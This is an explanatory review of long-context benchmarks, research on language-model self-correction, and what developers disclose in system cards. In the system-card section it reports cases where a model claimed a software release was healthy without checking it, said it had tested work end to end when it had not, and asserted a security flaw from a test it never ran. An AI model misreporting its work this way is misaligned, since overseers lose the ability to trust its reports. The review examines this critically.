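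The grading is also strict, since an answer has to satisfy every item on a checklist that averages 16.6 items. If errors were independent, a model that satisfied 92% of the items would solve about a quarter of the tasks. Dou and colleagues did find that success fell as inputs grew. For Claude Opus 4.5, it fell by more than 20 percentage points between the group with the shortest inputs and the group with the longest. But the groups contain different tasks, so the longer ones may be harder for other reasons. CL-bench is better evidence that models struggle to apply unfamiliar rules than that they struggle with long inputs.

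Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, kept the length at about 128,000 tokens and changed the difficulty instead. Each model received a list of about 26,000 random strings and had to find five neighbouring ones in alphabetical order. In one variation, the list also contained eight decoys, which were runs of five with two of the middle strings swapped. The table gives the percentage of 100 lists that each model got right at high reasoning effort:

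| Task | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the run of five | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Find the longest run | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Run of five, decoys scattered | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Run of five, decoys grouped near it | 98 | 70 | 64 |

Opus 4.6's score fell from 97% to 1% even though the input stayed the same length. When Jain and Velingker moved the same kind of decoys close to the target, the score recovered completely. Grouping the decoys may have helped the model find the target by making that part of the list stand out. Real documents vary in the same way, so a contract that puts every exception in one schedule should be easier for a model than an equally long one that scatters them.

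The number of items a model must check can matter more than the number of tokens. Jain and Velingker used shorter strings to fit 60,000 of them into the same 128,000 tokens, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 92% to 10%. Both runs allowed much longer answers than those in the table. Two inputs with the same number of tokens can therefore differ greatly in difficulty, and a usable length measured on one kind of document may not apply to another.

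### Whether newer models have solved the problem

Newer models stay accurate on retrieval at longer input lengths. On eight-needle MRCR, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 73.8% on inputs of 512,000 to 1 million, while its successor Astra scored 100% and 96.3%. Progress on GraphWalks is slower. According to Agentpedia's summary of the system card, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 on breadth-first items at 256,000 tokens and 68.1 at 1 million, and Mythos 5 scored 91.1 and 79.4. The Mythos result is the average of five trials at maximum effort, according to another summary by jc-aiwiki.

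Larger models also do better on long inputs. Verma ran the six-assignment task on two larger Qwen3 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Both were right in every trial up to 28,000 tokens, a length at which the 8-billion-parameter model usually failed. The models differ in more than size, but the comparison suggests that a decline at one length is not a permanent limit of the technology.

It is less clear whether the newest models also do better at tracking and aggregation. The commercial models in the LEAPS tests all came out before Astra. OpenAI's results include no MRCR scores for the Claude and Gemini models it compares with Astra elsewhere, and no MRCR or GraphWalks scores are known for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra's MRCR score is poor evidence that it is much better than Sol at following a long series of changes, though it may well be.

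Subquadratic's experience is a reason for caution about MRCR in particular. While training their model, Ramirez and colleagues saved many intermediate versions, called checkpoints, and at first treated a high MRCR score as an important sign of progress. Staff also used a consistent rubric to grade a fixed set of realistic exercises in analysing contracts, combining documents and reasoning about whole code repositories. The checkpoints with the best MRCR scores were not reliably the best at these exercises, and in some runs raising the MRCR score made the model worse at them. RULER scores matched performance on the exercises more closely, perhaps because RULER includes aggregation and tracing.

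Subquadratic has not published the grades, and its staff knew what they hoped to find. It also advertises its RULER score, so it has some interest in concluding that RULER is the better guide. Still, a company that sells long-context models has little to gain from admitting that a popular long-context test misled it. The finding concerns small differences between versions of one model, so it does not make the large gap between Sol and Astra meaningless. But it suggests that training towards MRCR may raise a model's score without making the model better at the work customers want done.

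### Whether more reasoning helps

Models can often do better on a long input if they write more before answering. Jain and Velingker asked models to find a run of items in alphabetical order within a list. GPT-5.4 found the run in 2% of the lists with no reasoning and in 62% with high reasoning effort. When they also raised its output limit from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, it found the run in 92%. Reaching the output limit was the main cause of failure across the models they tested.

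But a higher token limit did not bring results on the harder versions up to the level of the basic one. Jain and Velingker also reran five queries on which Opus 4.6 had run out of tokens, this time allowing it 64,000. It ran out again on some, and on the rest it wrote 50,000 to 60,000 tokens and then refused to answer. On CL-bench, higher effort raised GPT-5.1's success rate only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

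Yen and colleagues found that open models sometimes improved when the reasoning limit rose from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, but not when it rose again to 32,000. Some failures came from poor reasoning rather than too little reasoning. In two examples from a market-forecasting task, the answer equalled the last number in the data. The open model GPT-OSS-120B treated this as a rule and ignored the rest of the input.

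In the cup-swapping task, models often wrote out every swap, and one Qwen 3.5 model ran out of tokens after reaching swap 817. Copying out each step of a 128,000-token list takes about 128,000 tokens of reasoning, so a limit of 32,000 reasoning tokens may be too low to show whether more reasoning would help. Writing out every step also stops being possible long before the context window is full. GPT-6 Astra can output at most 128,000 tokens, so with a full window it would have to track most of the changes without writing them down, or use a program to do the counting.

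## Whether correction works without outside feedback, and whether repeating it helps

Writing more before answering lets a model check its steps as well as carry them out. Sceptics accept that a model can fix a mistake after a failed test exposes it, but doubt that it can reliably find the mistake alone. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask why a model that can correct itself doesn't "simply offer the correct answer in its initial attempt".

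"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" argues that a good prompt already draws out the model's best answer. A request to revise adds no facts about the problem, but the model still responds to its wording, and "find problems with your answer" implies that there are some. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. When asked to find problems with this answer, it reported a mistake in its calculation and gave a wrong total.

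The argument is weaker where checking is easier than solving. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. A model that first offers 81 × 99 can detect the error by multiplying, then try again. But deciding which of two readings of a contract is better takes the same judgement the second time as the first, so a second look may well repeat the mistake. Much of the dispute is about how many useful tasks are easier to check than to solve.

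### Early gains that relied on the answer key

Huang and colleagues had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version they copied earlier studies that had reported gains, and stopped as soon as the answer matched the answer key. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. Some of the accuracy figures, in per cent, were:

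| Model and test | First answer | Revised with the key | Revised without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, grade-school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Using the answer key makes the damage rate zero, because the model never revises a right answer. It also rewards guessing. The common-sense questions have five options each, so a program that picked at random among the options not yet tried would fix half of GPT-3.5's errors in two rounds and score 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

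Without the answer key, all four models in the study scored lower after two rounds of self-correction than at first, on every test they took. Some drops are small. GPT-4 answered only 200 of the common-sense questions, so its two-point loss amounts to four questions. Llama-2's fall from 62.0% to 36.5% in mathematics is much harder to attribute to chance.

Huang and colleagues found a second fault in *Self-Refine*, in the sentence-writing task that had produced one of the largest reported gains. The prompt for the first draft lacked a clear instruction to include every given word. With that prompt, GPT-3.5 included 61.1% of the words after revision. When the researchers added one, its first drafts included 81.8%, and revising them lowered the figure to 75.1%.

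Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found the same two faults in other well-known studies. They argue that a fair test must start from the best first answer the model can give with the information available. By that standard, they found no convincing evidence that prompting alone lets models correct themselves on general tasks. Correction worked with reliable outside feedback or after training on large sets of examples, often more than 100,000. The main difficulty was finding errors, since models could usually fix an answer once reliable feedback identified what was wrong.

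The survey also found a few tasks that suit unaided correction. For example, if a model lists politicians born in New York, it can check each name separately, and each check is easier than writing the whole list.

Kamoi and colleagues mainly covered research up to May 2024. Since then, developers have used training methods such as SCoRe, which reward a model for giving a better second answer, and reasoning models have learned to recheck their work before they answer. The old scores are therefore poor evidence about current models. Later experiments can still repeat the old faults, and some of the large gains reported in 2026 may come partly from weak first answers.

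### The arithmetic of repeated rounds

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) treats keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones as two separate abilities. A model can be good at one and bad at the other, and its accuracy after revision depends on both. With *a* for accuracy, *r* for the repair rate and *d* for the damage rate, as before, one round changes accuracy by

(1 − *a*)*r* − *ad*.

If the rates stay fixed, accuracy stops moving when this change is zero, which gives the limit mentioned earlier:

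*r*/(*r* + *d*).

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that each round multiplies the distance between a model's accuracy and this limit by 1 − *r* − *d*. The model's starting accuracy affects the initial distance but not the limit itself.

Suppose two systems both start at 80%. The first revises on its own judgement, repairing 15% of its errors and spoiling 5% of its right answers. The second has a good test to guide it, repairs 30% and spoils 1%. Their accuracy, in per cent, would be:

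| Round | *r* = 15%, *d* = 5% | *r* = 30%, *d* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 1 | 79.0 | 85.2 |
| 2 | 78.2 | 88.8 |
| 5 | 76.6 | 94.2 |
| Limit | 75.0 | 96.8 |

The first system repairs wrong answers at three times the rate it spoils right ones, but it has four times as many right answers as wrong ones, so it loses accuracy overall. Reducing damage would help it more than improving repair. Cutting its damage rate to 1% would raise its limit from 75% to 94%, while doubling its repair rate would raise it to only 86%.

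Yang and colleagues tested the formula on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. They measured the rates in one round and used them to predict accuracy in the next few. Accuracy over five rounds closely followed the predicted curve. Their set-up probably helped the formula fit, because they repeated the question each round and showed the model only its latest answer. In an ordinary chat, a model also sees its earlier revisions, which may make it defend an answer or keep switching. Yang and colleagues warn that real self-correction can be much more complex than the formula.

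Repair rates can fall from round to round, partly because the model fixes the easiest errors first. Suppose 20 answers out of 100 are wrong. Ten contain slips that the model repairs half the time, and ten rest on misreadings that it never repairs. If it leaves every right answer alone, its repair rate is 25% in the first round, 17% in the second and 10% in the third. The damage rate can fall in the same way, since in early rounds the model tends to spoil the right answers it is least sure of. Outside feedback also stops helping once a program passes every test, because the tests can't reveal the errors that remain. The 96.8% limit is therefore probably too high.

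Li's experiment shows both patterns. Each of the three models had up to three rounds to repair its wrong answers, and Li reports the best repair rate each model reached. GPT-3.5 repaired 27% of its errors when asked once and 68% over the three rounds. A fixed rate of 27% per round would have given 61%, so its repair rate held up over the repeated rounds. DeepSeek repaired 17% when asked once, and a fixed rate would have given 42% over three rounds. Instead, it reached 20% in the first of the three rounds and then stopped improving. Li sent back only wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't show how many right answers the extra rounds would have changed to wrong ones.

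### Where a second look helps

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, researchers had five models answer and then revise with no outside help. One of the tests, called SAT, gives a model a logical formula and asks for true-or-false values that satisfy all its conditions. Such values can be very hard to find, but a model can check them by substitution. Another, BBEH, is a collection of difficult reasoning puzzles. Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions, here in multiple-choice form. The published counts imply these repair and damage rates, in per cent, with repair first:

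| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50 / 6 | 15 / 24 | 10 / 63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74 / 0 | 14 / 24 | 12 / 77 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68 / <1 | 22 / 7 | 17 / 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58 / <1 | 24 / 25 | 19 / 52 |
| Gemini Pro | 100 / 0 | 9 / <1 | 16 / 27 |

On SAT, the models corrected about half or more of their errors and changed very few right answers to wrong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept every right answer and raised its accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6%. If it had just solved each formula again, it would probably have got some of those answers wrong, so it must have had some ability to tell which ones were right. This is good evidence against the broad claim that models cannot correct themselves without outside feedback.

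Accuracy also rose for all five models on Humanity's Last Exam, but the rates at which they spoiled right answers and repaired wrong ones were very different. Haiku spoiled 77% of its right answers and repaired 12% of its wrong ones, yet its score rose from 11.0% to 13.5%. It had so few right answers to lose that it could gain by changing answers almost at random. If these rates held, its score would level off near 14% with further rounds. The researchers report spoiled answers as a share of all questions, which is only 8.5% for Haiku and makes revision look much safer for right answers than it was. They did not compare revision with a vote among fresh attempts, so these gains may have little to do with correction.

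The researchers also had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate each type of BBEH puzzle for how easily a model could check its answer. Revision tended to help more on the types with higher ratings. It did the most harm in the word game Codenames, which has no single right answer to check. Haiku replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

Self-correction can fail even when answers are easy to check. In Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24, and one line of arithmetic shows whether an answer works. When Wan and colleagues applied the Self-Refine method to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, its accuracy on the game fell from 84.7% to 52.0%. With a checklist-based method, o3-mini's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 0%, which looks more like a problem with the format of its answers than a failure of reasoning.

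The wording of the request also affects how many wrong answers a model fixes and how many right ones it spoils. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions to revise the same first answers on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. All five lowered average accuracy, and the most neutral one did the least harm. Instructions that pushed harder for a change led models to spoil more additional right answers than the additional wrong ones they fixed.

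Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the full study's 82 combinations of model and task. Two of Zhang's results show how much the effect depends on the accuracy of the first answers. Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school mathematics and Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ both corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller model also made 19.1% of its right answers wrong, but its accuracy rose 25.5 points because only 17.4% of its first answers were right. The larger model made only 5.4% of its right answers wrong, but its accuracy fell 1.1 points because 89% of its first answers were right.

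A score of 17.4% is very low for Llama-3.1-8B on such easy problems. Some of Zhang's prompts ask only for a final answer, so the model may not have been able to work through the problems properly on its first attempt. If so, part of the 25-point gain comes from fixing a poor first prompt, like the gain from the unclear first prompt in *Self-Refine*.

Zhang also tried to predict from the first answer whether revision was worthwhile. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. But on a test of causal reasoning, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B from 56.1% to 83.7%, and revising selectively eliminated the entire gain. Zhang describes the selective results as exploratory, partly because the surviving records don't establish that the method was tested on entirely new questions.

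### Whether stronger models repair less

Li found that the most accurate of the three models corrected the smallest share of its errors. DeepSeek, which was right 94% of the time, corrected 17%, while GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, both around 70% accurate, corrected 27% and 29%. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer slips, so their remaining errors are deeper. By Li's count, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation mistakes, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's.

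The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, and with three more repairs it would have matched GPT-3.5. The models also classified their own errors, which requires an ability Li found unreliable.

The five-model study's results are mixed. On BBEH's open-answer questions, Gemini Pro was initially by far the most accurate model and repaired the smallest share of its errors, as Li would predict. But on the multiple-choice questions, where it was also far ahead, it repaired 25% of its errors, a larger share than three of the other four models. On SAT, it was again the most accurate and repaired all of its few errors, while Mistral Large, the weakest, repaired half. A strong model's remaining errors may be hard to repair mainly when it has no easy way to check them.

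Small models struggle to correct their mistakes even with help. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, tested eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic and logic. For each wrong answer, they showed the model its own reasoning and the right answer, and had it write a hint that did not give the answer away. The model then used the hint to try the question again. Accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 points, and longer hints tended to bring smaller gains.

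Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that cannot explain its error when it knows the answer is unlikely to explain it when it doesn't. That is reasonable, but a model can fail a second time for other reasons. The hint may be sound but the model too weak to use it, and some runs allowed as few as 256 tokens. Hard questions may also lead to both long hints and wrong answers, although short hints still did better in a manual check of 100 examples of similar difficulty. The researchers limit their conclusion to small models.

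### Reflection before the final answer

Supporters can reply that most of these tests miss the corrections a modern reasoning model makes before it answers. The model may try an approach, detect a contradiction and start again. A test that begins with the finished answer covers only the errors that remain. That would help explain why Gemini Pro gained so little from revision on BBEH, where its accuracy on open answers rose from 80.9% to 82.3%.

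Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined the reasoning itself. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models, the largest being a 685-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Another model marked each point where the reasoning reached a possible answer, and human reviewers judged 94% of a sample of these marks correct. Kang and colleagues treated each stretch between one possible answer and the next as a reflection.

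More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first possible answer took up 17% to 48% of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, even though the hard ones gave them more errors to find.

These percentages slightly understate what reflection achieved, because a model that is usually right has few errors to correct. If 80% of its first answers are right, a gain of 3 points removes 15% of its errors. The study also doesn't count corrections made before the first possible answer appears, such as when a model writes "wait" halfway through a calculation and fixes a wrong sign. The results show that rechecking a finished answer adds little in mathematics, but they don't show how much models gain from backtracking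 earlier.

Reflection may be more useful as training material. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on correct solutions cut off at the first possible answer, the sixth, or points in between, with the same number of tokens in every version of the training data. Models trained on the longest solutions scored about 4 points higher in accuracy than those trained on the shortest, and almost all of the difference came from better first answers. The models seem to have learned to solve problems better rather than to correct themselves. Kang and colleagues suggest that the longer solutions show several routes to the same answer.

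*Illusions of reflection* (2025) reports results from a more open-ended task, in which models had to supply test questions under rules that included a ban on copying existing ones. Reflection raised the pass rate for every model, but in 85% of 567 attempts the model repeated the same kind of failure. In one case, o4-mini mentioned the ban on copying while choosing a prohibited question. Pass rates rose by an average of 3.6 percentage points for reasoning models and 11.1 for other models. The results varied too much between sessions to show that reasoning models were worse, but they give no sign of an advantage.

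### Judging work that has no answer key

Outside mathematics and programming, a model often has to rely on its own judgment of its work. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested that judgment by asking six models to match three handwritten exam answers to their writers' ages and state their confidence. For five of the six, higher confidence did not go with better accuracy. DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time but reported an average confidence of 88%. Matching writing style to age is partly guesswork, and three texts are a very small sample, so this is weak evidence about other tasks.

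The research group Epoch AI has tested newer models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, graded by the same standards as human work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for employees. On the research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

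Both tendencies would limit self-correction. A model that rates its draft above a better one is unlikely to change it, and may simply approve the draft when asked for a critique. Hong did not measure repair or damage rates, so the study cannot show how many faults a second pass would have fixed. Shao and colleagues reduced similar leniency by rewarding honest assessments, but their training began with proofs scored by mathematicians, and it would be harder to agree on such scores for a research plan.

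## What developers publish and who outside may inspect it

Epoch AI could grade finished work without help from the companies that built the models. Repeating a developer's own test is harder because an outsider needs the exact settings and sometimes a version of the model that the public can't use. For Claude, the main public source of these details is the system card, and Anthropic's recent system cards run to hundreds of pages.

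The leading developers don't report the same long-context tests. Anthropic published GraphWalks scores for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, and OpenAI published eight-needle MRCR scores for GPT-6 Astra in September. IntuitionLabs found no needle or RULER score for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Nobody can rank the three models from these figures, since MRCR and GraphWalks test different skills.

Moonshot is more open than Anthropic about how its model works, and has published which kinds of layer K3 uses. The DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!* lists the architecture, parameter count, and training data and methods of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed, so outsiders cannot tell from published documents whether Claude compresses earlier tokens or at what context length Anthropic trained it.

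Moonshot also releases the weights of its Kimi models, so anyone with enough hardware can run the missing tests. Not every Chinese developer does this for its best model. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that Alibaba had not released the weights of Qwen4-Max, which it launched as a rival to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

### A GraphWalks score, from table to footnote

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, gives the model 80.0% on GraphWalks' breadth-first items and 97.7% on its parents items, for inputs of 256,000 to 1 million tokens. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, gives separate scores for the same model at the two lengths:

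| Items | 256,000 tokens | 1 million tokens | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | 85.7 | 74.3 | 80.0 |
| Parents | 99.9 | 95.5 | 97.7 |

The averages match the April figures exactly, so the single score of 80.0% combined two results that were 11.4 points apart. Someone who read only the April card could not have known that the model did much worse at a million tokens than at a quarter of that length.

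According to a footnote in the April card, outsiders cannot reproduce the result through Anthropic's public interface because half of the problems exceed its million-token limit. The June card repeats this warning for the 1-million-token set. OpenAI created GraphWalks, so the "1M" label probably counts tokens as OpenAI's models split text, and the same graph takes up more tokens on Claude. Anthropic must have run its tests with a higher limit than it offers customers. A customer could try to reproduce Mythos 5's score of 91.1 at 256,000 tokens, but not its 79.4 at a million, the score that matters most for a claim about million-token windows.

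Reproducing the results also requires access to the same model. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 only to selected partners. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 and is available to everyone, but it has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. GraphWalks prompts are lists of random links, which are unlikely to trigger those safeguards, so Fable should be a fair substitute on that test. It is a worse substitute on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks. Anthropic found that 20.9% of Fable's trials there hit a safety refusal and were finished by the older Claude Opus 4.8. Fable scored 84.3% and Mythos 88%.

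Anthropic's version of GraphWalks differs from the published one in two ways. First, Anthropic gives a correct empty list a score of 1, where the original formula gives 0. An empty list is correct when, for example, a question asks for the points three steps from a given start and there are none. Second, Anthropic rewrote the instructions to ask for points at exactly a given number of steps, because the original wording could be read as including closer ones.

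Both changes seem sensible, but they complicate comparisons between companies. The June card compares Mythos 5's score of 79.4 with GPT-5.5's 45.4, which Anthropic took from OpenAI's announcement. Unless OpenAI made the same changes, the two models were scored on slightly different tests. If a tenth of the questions had empty answers, for example, the first change alone could account for up to 10 points of the 34-point gap, which would make the gap a poor measure of how far apart the models are.

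Anthropic averaged each Claude score over five trials, but its GraphWalks table has no error ranges. Another table in the June card shows what they would add. On DeepSearchQA, a set of 900 research questions, Mythos 5 got 87.0% fully right, give or take 2.2 points. The usual formula for a 95% range gives the same margin:

1.96 × √(0.87 × 0.13 / 900) ≈ 0.022.

With 100 questions, the margin would be 6.6 points. Repeating the questions five times reduces the effect of chance in the model's answers, but it doesn't show how the model would do on new questions. Without the number of questions and the spread of scores, readers can't judge whether Mythos 5's lead of 5.1 points over Mythos Preview at a million tokens would hold on new graphs.

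Anthropic gives far more detail on the easiest of the four GraphWalks results than on the other three. Mythos 5 averaged 99.96 on parents items at 256,000 tokens because four of its five runs missed one point in the same problem and the fifth was perfect. The same breakdown for the breadth-first items at a million tokens would be much more useful because it could show whether the model fails on a few very large graphs or makes small errors on most graphs.

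### Settings that change between cards

Anthropic often changes how it runs a test from one card to the next:

| Test | April card (Mythos Preview) | June card (Mythos 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GraphWalks | One score for both lengths | Separate scores for each length |
| BrowseComp | Up to 3 million tokens in total, compaction at 200,000 | Up to 10 million tokens in total, compaction at 200,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Up to 3 million tokens in total, compaction every 50,000 | Up to 1 million tokens in total, no compaction |
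| Terminal-Bench | Version 2.0, Terminus-2 harness, maximum effort | Version 2.1, mini-SWE-agent harness, high effort |

On BrowseComp, the score rose from 86.9% to 88.0%, while the token limit more than tripled. Mythos Preview used only 226,000 tokens per task on average, so most questions would not have needed the higher limit. But a model probably searches longest on the questions it still gets wrong. The 1.1-point gain could come from the new model, the higher limit or chance.

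Changing the harness affected the score more than changing the model did. Mythos 5 reached 93.3% on BrowseComp when Anthropic let it hand parts of the search to helper agents. The same card also reports 88.0%, so "Mythos 5 on BrowseComp" can refer to either score.

The compaction settings are relevant to the dispute about whether long windows are necessary. On Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic had Mythos Preview compact its context every 50,000 tokens, although the model could take a million. Its score of 64.7% is therefore for a short-context system, the kind that Belcak and colleagues recommend. Anthropic left compaction off for DRACO, a set of research tasks run with a budget of 980,000 tokens, saying that it did not help much. These choices suggest that Anthropic, like Moonshot, doesn't find that a fuller window is always better.

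Anthropic gives clear reasons for some changes. It switched harnesses on Terminal-Bench because the old one timed out 2.7 times as often at one effort setting. It plans to drop GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, because it considers the test saturated. It also shows how much test settings can affect scores. With corrected tasks and a four-hour time limit, Mythos Preview's Terminal-Bench score rose from 82% to 92.1%, and GPT-5.4's from 68.3% to 75.3%.

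The cards also contain two rare cases where separate teams ran nearly the same test on the same model. Harbor, which maintains the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, measured GPT-5.5 at 81%, and Anthropic measured it at 83%. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, the testing project MathArena gave Claude Opus 4.6 47.0%, and Anthropic gave it 42.3%. Differences of this size seem normal even between careful testers, so a lead of two or three points in a developer's table means little.

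Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, makes the largest change. Its contents list has only one test under "Long context", ProgramBench, which the June card had placed among the coding tests. The test gives an agent a finished program and its documentation, but no source code or internet access, and the agent has to write new code that behaves the same way. In June, Anthropic used 166 of the 200 tasks, excluding those on which the original program failed too many of the hidden checks. The agent had up to five episodes of up to a million tokens each.

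ProgramBench measures something different from GraphWalks. Its score depends on coding skill and the harness as well as the context window, because material builds up as the agent works and the agent can keep its progress in files. It does not vary the length of a fixed input, so it cannot show how accuracy changes with length. ByteDance's *EdgeBench* suggests that a large window helps most in long agent runs, which would be a good reason to prefer a test like ProgramBench. Saturation would explain why Anthropic might drop GraphWalks' parents items, but not why it would drop the breadth-first items at a million tokens, where Mythos 5 was still 20 points short of a perfect score.

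The new test is probably harder for the public to repeat. In June, Anthropic reported no ProgramBench score for Fable 5 because the model's safeguards block attempts to reconstruct a compiled program, which they class as a cybersecurity risk. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1's safeguards to block the same kinds of risky request, though it relaxed them for finding flaws in source code. If they still block reconstruction, most customers can't run the only long-context test in the contents list on the model they pay for.

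### How the cards treat self-correction

None of the three tables of contents lists a section on self-correction. ProgramBench is again the closest thing to a measurement. In the June card, Mythos 5's pass rate on the hidden checks rises from 84% with one episode to 93% with five, and Opus 4.8's rises from 79% to 88%. If each episode continues from the one before, Mythos 5 removed 56% of the failures left after the first episode over the next four, and Opus 4.8 removed 43%. These net figures don't separate repaired code from newly broken code, and they count as failures any parts of the program the agent had not yet written.

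The cards contain more information about whether a model checks its work. Anthropic lists examples in which Mythos 5 fell short of its human researchers. In one, the model reported that a software release was healthy without verifying it properly. In another, it claimed to have tested some work end to end when it had not. In a third, it concluded from a test it never ran that it had found a security flaw. External feedback was apparently available in these cases, but the model didn't use it. Tests help an agent correct itself only if it runs them and reports the results accurately.

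These are selected examples, so they show that the fault exists but not how common it is. The June card also has sections on overconfidence, lazy investigation and the uncritical reporting of flawed results, which come closer to measuring how common it is. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has finished a task. However, when asked factual questions without access to sources, it declines to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones.

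One good sign comes from mathematics, where only one of Mythos 5's 240 attempts at the 2026 Olympiad problems was marked down by more than one judge. In that attempt, the model proved only a special case and did not claim a full solution, so it assessed its work correctly but did not repair it.

Experts who worked with the newest model were less impressed by its judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's November card on a biology exercise in which Mythos 5.2 overestimated the novelty of ideas that were minor variations on existing work. Anthropic reported this despite having every reason to hope for a different result. The finding resembles Epoch AI's observation that models prefer their own output to better human work.

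Anthropic let copies of Mythos Preview read staff discussions about the model and asked them to describe its habits. The April card also quotes one copy, which called itself "somewhat better at noticing its own flaws than at not having them". Anthropic warns that the model tends to produce overly neat accounts. Li's experiment, in which models' reports about their errors did not match their ability to fix them, is another reason to treat such a description as an anecdote.

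### Why developers hold back detail

Anthropic's cards partly support the concern that published tests leak into training data. Before relying on Mythos Preview's BrowseComp score, Anthropic asked the model the same questions with no tools and no reasoning. It answered 24.0% correctly, although the test is meant to require web searches. Some of those answers were long and showed deduction. Among the short ones, 15.1% were right, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on how much the model had memorised.

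Developers can avoid this by keeping questions secret, as the company Surge AI does with RiemannBench, a set of 25 research-level mathematics problems. Secrecy protects the test but prevents outsiders from repeating it. This conflict is much milder for long-context tests, because anyone with the program that generates GraphWalks problems could make new graphs that no model has seen. The risk of leakage is no reason to withhold the prompts, the scoring code or the settings.

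Grading raises a separate obstacle. DRACO used a Google model as its main judge, and Google has since withdrawn that model, so even a complete description of the method cannot help much in reproducing the original scores. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge and noted that the choice of judge can move scores by 10 to 25 points, although the ranking of the systems stays the same.

Fear of misuse mainly limits who can run the models. In April, Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have been able to apply for access to Mythos 5.2 since November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Someone who only wants to check a claim about reading contracts would normally have to use Fable.

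System cards also exist largely to assess danger. Anthropic's safety policy requires the company to explain how a significantly more capable model changes its assessment of catastrophic risks, and the cards do this at length. The June card has more than 300 pages, of which fewer than three cover GraphWalks. The cards were not designed to address harms such as an inaccurate answer about a long contract, though that is a serious problem for the customer.

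Competition probably explains the most important omissions, such as how Subquadratic's model selects tokens. A developer that published its architecture, training lengths and methods for long inputs would help its rivals build the same thing. Anthropic used a similar argument when it decided what an outside evaluator could publish.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The non-profit evaluator METR recently had much closer access to Anthropic, a leading developer, than outsiders usually get. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. The evaluators held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which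 METR used mostly to analyse data.

METR assessed how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, not self-correction. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main evidence was an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before for Anthropic's models, and 1.4 times as fast for models from all developers. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

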